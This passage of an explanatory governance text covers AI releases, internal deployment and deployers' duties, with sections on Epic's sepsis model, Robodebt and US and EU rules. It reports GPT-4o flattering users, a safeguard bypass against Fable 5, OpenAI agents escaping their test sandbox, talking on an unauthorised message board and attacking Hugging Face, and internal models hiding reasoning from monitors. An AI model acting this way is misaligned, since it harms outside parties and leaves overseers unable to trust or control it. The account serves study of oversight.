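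The A/B tests couldn't show whether the testers were right, because people tend to like flattery and the new version would have scored well whether it was more helpful or only more flattering. The testers' judgement was vague, but it was evidence about something the user ratings didn't measure. At the time, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, its term for excessive agreement with users. OpenAI also hadn't asked the testers to look for it specifically, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

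OpenAI then added a sycophancy test to its release process. The test should help catch the same fault again, but the next fault may be one that nobody has a test for. Requiring someone to investigate testers' doubts before a release would cover more cases, but it would also cause some needless delays, since testers can dislike a harmless change in tone.

OpenAI could easily roll back the update because it ran the model itself and still had the previous version. If it had published the new weights, anyone who preferred the flattering version could have kept using it. The rollback still couldn't help users who had already acted on bad advice.

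### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government licence requirement led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

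The government cited national security, but Anthropic said that the letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its product back, said that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

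Hoefer cautions that the letter wasn't public and that much of the evidence was second-hand. At least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work described it as defensive research rather than a jailbreak. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter, but that confirmation didn't establish whether the danger was new.

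The disagreement was partly about which rule to apply. Hoefer distinguishes a narrow rule, which restricts only models that give an enemy something new, from a broader one, which restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence depends on the narrow rule, under which suspending Fable 5 would achieve little if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The broader rule is easier to apply, because officials don't have to compare a model with whatever else is available, and more cautious, because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread.

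That last argument is stronger for open weights than for Fable 5, which stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The government could reasonably wait somewhat longer for evidence about Fable 5, because Anthropic could switch it off within hours. Waiting still carried some risk, because attackers could have used the model in the meantime or trained a copy on its answers.

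Lawyers also disagreed about the government's power to act. The Miami Herald reported that export control experts questioned whether the rules covered a model that people use remotely, without receiving a copy. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. Hoefer describes a group of experts urging the government to reverse its decision. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order. According to S&P Global (2026), he said no such review was required.

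Anthropic trained an additional filter that, by its account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including giving government testers earlier access to some future models and telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations at first.

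Anthropic objected to the order, but not to the idea that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release. It wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for jailbreaks, which would score each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
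- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first point. A jailbreak that attackers were using to cause devastating damage to power grids would be in the most severe class, and Anthropic says it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Such a scale could let companies and officials agree beforehand which jailbreaks call for a new filter and which call for a shutdown, but they would still need someone other than the developer to check the scores.

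Customers had no time to prepare for the suspension. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, warned that products that automatically used Anthropic's newest model might stop working. Anthropic's older models remained available, but the firm advised customers to check whether contracts, regulations or their own testing procedures required a review before they switched. A company that depends on a hosted model needs a replacement it has already tested, because its supplier may have to withdraw the model with less than a day's notice.

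As Anthropic described it, the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. It didn't restrict American staff, so they could still have been using the model internally after the public lost access.

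## Using a model inside the company that built it

Staff at an AI company usually use a new model before anyone else. The company needs no contract or public website to give them access, and it can use the model while still deciding whether to release it to outsiders. For example, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development.

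Much of the work is programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff first copied short pieces of code from early chatbots by hand, and later used agents that write and edit entire files. Companies also use models to run AI experiments, generate training data, test other models and maintain the systems that models run on. OpenAI's researchers have used Codex, the company's coding tool, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases.

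Charnock and colleagues call these "privileged tasks" because they shape how the company builds and runs its AI. They count any model that does such work as internally deployed, even if the public can use it too. Earlier definitions cover only models that nobody outside the company can use. The wider definition is more useful for judging risk, since a model that edits training code can do the same damage whether or not the public can use it.

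### Why rules about release miss this stage

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that regulators require little disclosure about internal use and that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders. Yet companies often configure a model differently for their own staff, give it privileged access and use it for high-stakes work. There are also no outside users to complain. The public noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but nobody outside Northmoor would notice if Tern began writing poor safety tests for its successor. Northmoor would have to report on the successor only when it released it, perhaps months after deciding to let Tern write the tests.

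Some newer rules cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to describe how they have used a model in building and testing AI. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Californian law nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose.

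### What could go wrong

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) describes the dangers of internal deployment and possible ways to govern it. The paper considers only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, and acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies use them. The dangers it describes are therefore mostly scenarios rather than past accidents.

In one scenario from the report, as Charnock and colleagues summarise it, a model exploits its access to model weights or to the systems that train new models. It might do so by scheming, which means pursuing aims its developers don't share while deceiving them. In another, a few insiders use a very capable model for their own ends, and nobody outside the company can check them. Stix and colleagues propose regular reports on internal use, along with evaluation or oversight by outside bodies. They also suggest that regulators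 could in theory interpret some existing rules to cover internal deployment.

Software that monitors a model may catch it scheming, but it does much less to prevent misuse by insiders, who may also control the monitoring. A company has its own reasons to fix a model that sabotages its work, but less reason to limit the power of the people who run the company, so the case for outside oversight of those people is especially strong.

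### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues work out what regular reports on internal use should contain. They propose four kinds of disclosure, each with its own costs:

| Kind of information | Examples | What outsiders could learn | Costs and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; share of computing power that internal models use | How fast AI is improving inside the company, and which new dangers it brings | Reveals strategy, may push competitors to speed up, and requires expensive tests |
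| Usage | Tasks the model does; how long it works without human direction | How serious an accident could be | Reveals working methods and may draw criticism for light supervision |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; results of attempts to defeat them | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Could help attackers or a misaligned model evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; responses to bad behaviour | Who controls the model, and whether staff can raise concerns | May embarrass the company, discourage it from examining itself, or give competitors an excuse for equally weak rules |

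Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying it widely within the company. The disclosure lets outsiders debate whether that was enough time.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies reduce the drawbacks of disclosure by publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This should protect most trade secrets and security measures. It helps companies with poor practices less, because a regulator may act on what it learns, but that is also a good reason to tell the regulator. The researchers recommend confidential reports where figures on computing power might provoke a race. The public would then lose one of the clearer signs of how quickly companies are handing AI research over to AI.

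A company that can't disclose everything should start by disclosing what misbehaviour it monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

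Some people think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false claim leaves a written record that regulators can use later. But the record helps only if somebody discovers that the claim was false. Direct access is a better check, because it can also reveal problems that an honest company hasn't noticed. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

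### OpenAI's long-running model

Internal use can uncover problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that staff had used the model on open-ended problems, including work that OpenAI says disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

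The model's persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things its users didn't want, and OpenAI's earlier tests had missed some of these failures. OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions rather than single steps, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

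OpenAI reasonably presents this as evidence for deploying models gradually. The company learned something its tests hadn't shown, and could stop the model without disrupting customers. Gradual deployment works only if early failures are small and somebody recognises them. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

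AI agents escaped the isolated environment of their hacking test, communicated with one another without permission, and then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

Staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team found that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had accessed the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

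On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses its security team had found, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The agents soon found another way to misuse the rebuilt service.

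The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, that it found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, and that it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

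OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, more than three weeks after on-call staff had let them continue. It describes the halt as part of the security response and doesn't say who ordered it. The company also quarantined the research model's weights. The later two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as another reason for caution.

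OpenAI had given these internal tests weaker protection than its public products. In later tests, giving models ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which on-call staff didn't do in June.

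OpenAI has since set clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty should now be enough to stop a test, whereas the June test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The rule will interrupt some harmless research, but another intrusion would be much worse.

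METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis of the incident. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and June and how they responded on 19 July. The investigators could say much more about the agents' behaviour than about the decisions that let the tests continue.

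A rule triggered by public release would never have applied to the research model, and one triggered by internal deployment might not have either, because the model was being tested rather than helping staff with their work. To cover a case like this, a rule would have to apply whenever a capable model can take actions on a company's computers, including during training and testing.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

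After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at developing future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the rule on 30 November 2026, in an essay that also covered a delay in training the next model and a pause in general releases.

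The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each version of AI helps to build a better one. People still direct this work, but AI already seems to be speeding it up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's researchers believed that AI's help explained much of the increase.

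Waiting two weeks to use a new model internally delays research by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose Northmoor would need 120 days to build Tern's successor with its older model, and Tern would make the work 1.5 times as fast. If staff can use Tern from the start, the job takes 80 days. If they have to wait 14 days, they do 14 days' work at the old speed and the remaining 106 days' work in about 71 days, so the job takes about 85 days in total, a delay of less than five days.

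If the new model makes the work s times as fast, a wait of w days delays the work by w × (1 − 1/s) days, provided that the wait ends before the work does. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore cause a delay of seven days if the model doubled the speed of the work, and nearly 14 if the speed-up were very large. The rule does little to slow modest improvements, but it would keep a model that could build its successor in an afternoon from starting for 14 days.

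Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He wants the law to require it of all frontier developers, and he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. In the Northmoor example, the longer wait would mean a delay of 20 to 30 days. Staff would have more time to find faults in Tern before it could affect its successor, but the wait would still end on a fixed date, whatever they had found.

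The exemption could also be difficult to apply. Training a model to follow long instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and better at AI research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is deeply sceptical of Anthropic's motives, objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. It adds that Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the work that used the new model. This is a good objection even if Anthropic is sincere, since researchers under pressure may persuade themselves that useful work counts as safety work. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so one possible remedy is for METR to examine the logs.

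### Keeping the strongest models inside

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing over whether future frontier models should be for internal use only. Some also questioned whether the companies should train new models at all, while others thought they could solve the safety problems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Employees may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers can't tell how many people hold each view or how directly they work with the models.

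IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that, according to its sources, some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. If so, keeping the models internal would protect the public from some misuse, since fewer people could ask them for help with a crime. It would protect less against models that act on their own, because the company's staff would still give them difficult tasks and access to valuable systems.

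Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The Hugging Face incident supports the first point, since OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, in which the companies offer restricted versions for business, science and mathematics without releasing a model's full abilities. Outsiders would then get some of the benefits and could report some of the faults. If a company kept its strongest model to itself, only that company could use it for research and business, and customers could neither test it nor refuse to buy it. The quarterly risk summary that California requires might be one of the few regular accounts of the model that outsiders receive.

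## How hospitals and public agencies decide to use AI

Hospitals and public agencies often use AI that another organisation designed. In 2024, ONC, the US government's health technology office, surveyed hospitals about predictive AI (software that sorts patients or gives each one a risk score). Among hospitals that used it, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplied their electronic records, although half also used tools they had built themselves. A hospital that buys such a tool may not be able to see exactly how it works, but the hospital controls which patients the tool covers, who sees the results and what staff do with them.

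### A deployer's choices in order

Before choosing a product, a deployer has to decide whether to automate the task at all. Suppose a benefits office wants to use Tern to write letters to claimants. If claimants misunderstand the current letters because the benefit rules are confusing, Tern may only produce confusing letters faster. If the office also wants to use Tern to decide claims, its lawyers need to establish whether the law allows that and how it requires officials to calculate a payment, neither of which an accuracy test can determine.

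The office has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. It can insist on testing Tern with its own records, getting notice before Northmoor changes the model, and keeping its data if it switches suppliers. Once the office has retrained its staff and closed the old system, Northmoor has less reason to agree to these terms.

Local testing means running a tool on the institution's own cases. A hospital can start by recording the tool's warnings without showing them to staff, then compare them with what happened to the patients. It also has to choose the score at which the tool raises an alarm. A lower score catches more sick patients but interrupts nurses more often for patients who are fine, so the right score depends partly on how many nurses are on duty.

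Staff need the authority to disagree with the tool. If a nurse has to write a justification whenever she ignores a warning, but not when she follows one, she will probably follow some warnings that she doesn't believe. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the organisation that authorises an action and bears the consequences should have the final say over it, while developers should keep strong control over releasing dangerous models. The paper also promotes Wang's own system for recording approvals. Wang's main point is sound, since a supplier doesn't know how busy a ward is or what a patient told the doctor that morning. But a patient often bears more of the consequences than the hospital does, so giving the hospital the final say doesn't by itself protect the patient.

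People affected by a decision therefore need to know about it and be able to appeal to an official who can change it, preferably before they lose any money. The office should also count successful appeals, because 50 claimants with the same complaint may have found a fault in the system.

Somebody has to keep checking the results after launch, because the patients, the staff's habits and the software can all change. Monitoring is of little use unless the deployer has decided which results would make it switch the tool off, who can order that, and how staff would work without the tool. *Responsible AI is now a governance risk, not an ethics debate*, an opinion article in Monash Lens, lists weak procedures for reporting harm and systems with no clear owner among the common gaps.

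### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly but often find hard to recognise. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for electronic health records, released a model that uses a patient's records to calculate their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Hospitals had several reasons to adopt Epic's sepsis prediction model that had little to do with its accuracy. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* quotes researchers who attributed the spread of such tools to loose federal regulation and the ease of adding them to hospitals' existing records system. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gave managers a reason to be seen acting on the disease. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic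 pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million to adopt its prediction tools.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

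Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At the alarm level the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. By these figures, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without it.

An alarm is also useful only if doctors learn something new from it. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays in which it raised an alarm. A doctor who investigated every alarm would therefore rarely have found a patient whose treatment was late.

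Much of the gap between Epic's figures and the researchers' came from how each defined sepsis and its onset. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated a clinician's intervention as the start of the disease. The researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. A model can look accurate if it raises a patient's score after a doctor orders antibiotics, when the doctor no longer needs a warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a later team suspected some of the model's data reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis.

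Epic disputed the study. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objections, including that the researchers hadn't adjusted the model to Michigan's patients and had ignored two other studies of its performance. But if a model needs adjusting to each hospital, hospitals have even more reason to test it locally, because they can't rely on the developer's general figures. Epic also told Becker's that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at one health system and 7% at another after they adopted the model. If the model caused those declines, they matter more than its AUC, but hospitals that install a sepsis alarm may also train staff and pay more attention to the disease, which could reduce deaths too.

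Outside tests of the model gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The warnings might therefore be least reliable at the hospitals that most need them, because those hospitals have many very sick patients.

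Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. To compare them fairly, the researchers set the alarm level at each site so that each version would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

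| Test | AUC | Cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2021 study | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four systems, 2026 study | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 7% to 14% |
| Version 2, four systems, 2026 study | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but most of its alarms were still false. Depending on the site, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours would greatly reduce interruptions, but it wouldn't make each alarm more accurate.

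The study also shows why one hospital can't simply copy another's settings. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set its alarm at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more patients. The study excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients became ill within an hour, before a blood count was available, and the model isn't reliable without one.

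The researchers didn't test whether version 2 saves lives, so hospitals still have to decide whether its earlier warnings justify the extra work. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned off the first version's alarms. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

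### How many hospitals test their tools

The latest published national figures come from the 2024 survey. ONC reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 79% checked or monitored models after introducing them. The share that evaluated all or most of their models was lower, at 71% for accuracy, up from 63%, and 57% for bias, up from 44%.

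These figures probably show real progress, but they come from the hospitals themselves, and only 51% of those invited responded. The survey doesn't show how good the tests were or whether a bad result led anyone to drop a tool. It is also worrying that 15% of hospitals said they didn't know whether they evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they evaluated them for bias. The person answering was usually meant to be the one who knew most about the hospital's technology.

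Larger hospitals and those belonging to a group were more likely to test models locally. A small hospital may lack the specialists to run a test and may have too few patients for a precise result. If it sees 30 sepsis cases in a year and a model catches 18, the measured detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 75%. Pooling results with similar hospitals would give a better estimate, but the Epic results show that using the same software does not make hospitals similar enough.

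### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple automation with no model that learned from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. The system compared two sets of records, divided one number by another and sent letters. It is still relevant here because the software carried out an unlawful design as officials had intended.

The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed the total for the year. The system divided that total by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

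Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while she was claiming. The system would average her $26,000 over the whole year, giving $1,000 a fortnight, and count $13,000 as unreported income for the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. The department would ask her to prove otherwise and demand repayment if she couldn't, perhaps because she no longer had payslips from several years earlier.

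In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, authorised further work on the proposal in February 2015. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals in his area. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, later found that the papers before the committee mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

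The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials at the other department while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct in 2017 by intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

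By the end of 2016, the public was criticising the scheme's accuracy and questioning its legality. The department paused it in January 2017 but resumed it after the Ombudsman's report that April. Welfare recipients also won appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. Each decision could help the person who appealed without making the department change its method for everyone else.

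In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. That November, the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It later cancelled the affected debts and promised to repay what it had collected. When he approved a class action settlement in June 2021, the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

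The harm was not only financial. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a phrase Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Ordinary software testing wouldn't have prevented this. An engineer who checked the code against its specification would have found that it divided by 26 correctly. Testing it on people whose real fortnightly earnings were known would have revealed the errors, but a more accurate estimate might still have been unlawful, because the law specified how to calculate income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was struck by how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal and how far they would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings.

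### Rules for American federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which regulates how US federal agencies use AI. The memorandum, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells agencies to adopt AI faster but adds safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights, health or access to public services. This category replaced two earlier ones, for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*).

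The memorandum presumes that many uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, deciding whether someone keeps receiving benefits, and detecting benefit fraud. An agency official can decide that a use doesn't meet the definition, but must explain why in writing. Having a human make the final decision doesn't automatically exempt the system, which is sensible because a busy official may approve whatever the software recommends.

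Before starting a high-impact use, an agency must test the system and assess its likely effects, including how it compares with existing procedures. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model can send it test cases and examine the answers. The agency must also train staff, monitor the system, provide suitable human oversight, collect feedback and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal.

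An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must conclude in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work, and must reconsider the waiver every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, although people should be able to choose whether to take part when possible. The exemption helps agencies learn, but Microsoft's tests of GPT-4 in India showed how easily a trial can expose the public to an unapproved system.

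Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. By the same date, they had to publish a summary of each waiver and each decision that a listed use wasn't high-impact, or state that they had none. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish their test results or impact assessments. A list of exceptions is weak evidence of how well an agency's tools work, because an agency that reports no waivers may have met every requirement or may have classified few of its systems as high-impact.

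The rules also wouldn't cover a system like Robodebt, because M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, however much harm they could do. Other laws still apply, but a benefits agency could avoid M-25-21's safeguards by choosing a crude formula over a more accurate model.

### Deployers' duties in the European Union

Articles 26 and 27 of the EU's AI Act impose similar duties on organisations that use "high-risk" AI, including many private ones. The Act places separate duties on the developers of these systems. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but Wang points out that they remain free to organise their own staff and resources for human oversight.

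| Choice | US federal agencies, M-25-21 | EU deployers, Articles 26 and 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Test the system, assess its effects and have an official accept the risk | Follow the instructions; some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights |
| Staff authority | Train operators and provide suitable human oversight | Assign oversight to trained people who have the authority to carry it out |
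| People affected | Offer human review and an appeal where appropriate | Tell people when certain systems help make decisions about them |
| Monitoring | Test and review the system regularly | Monitor it, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents |
| Stopping | End a high-impact use that breaks the rules | Suspend a use that may endanger health, safety or rights, and notify the provider and authorities |

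Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who the system could affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

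A hospital would need this assessment for software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. It generally wouldn't need one for a sepsis alarm that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, although Article 26 would still apply. Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported that a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for uses that the Act lists individually, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay gives hospitals and agencies more time to train staff, but people affected by their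 systems will wait longer for these protections.

### Whether the procedures become paperwork

Some people object that organisations will learn to complete the forms without changing their decisions. Robodebt is strong evidence for this. A Cabinet committee, government lawyers and an Ombudsman's investigation all examined the scheme, and none of them stopped it. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the royal commission found the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". If officials use an inadequate review to answer their critics, it can do more harm than having no review.

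Hospitals may have a milder version of the problem. ONC found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one person or group responsible for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. Several reviewers may notice more faults, but each may assume that another has checked. Some hospitals kept using Epic's original model, which suggests that they either didn't look for better evidence or found it and used the model anyway, although a few may have had good local results.

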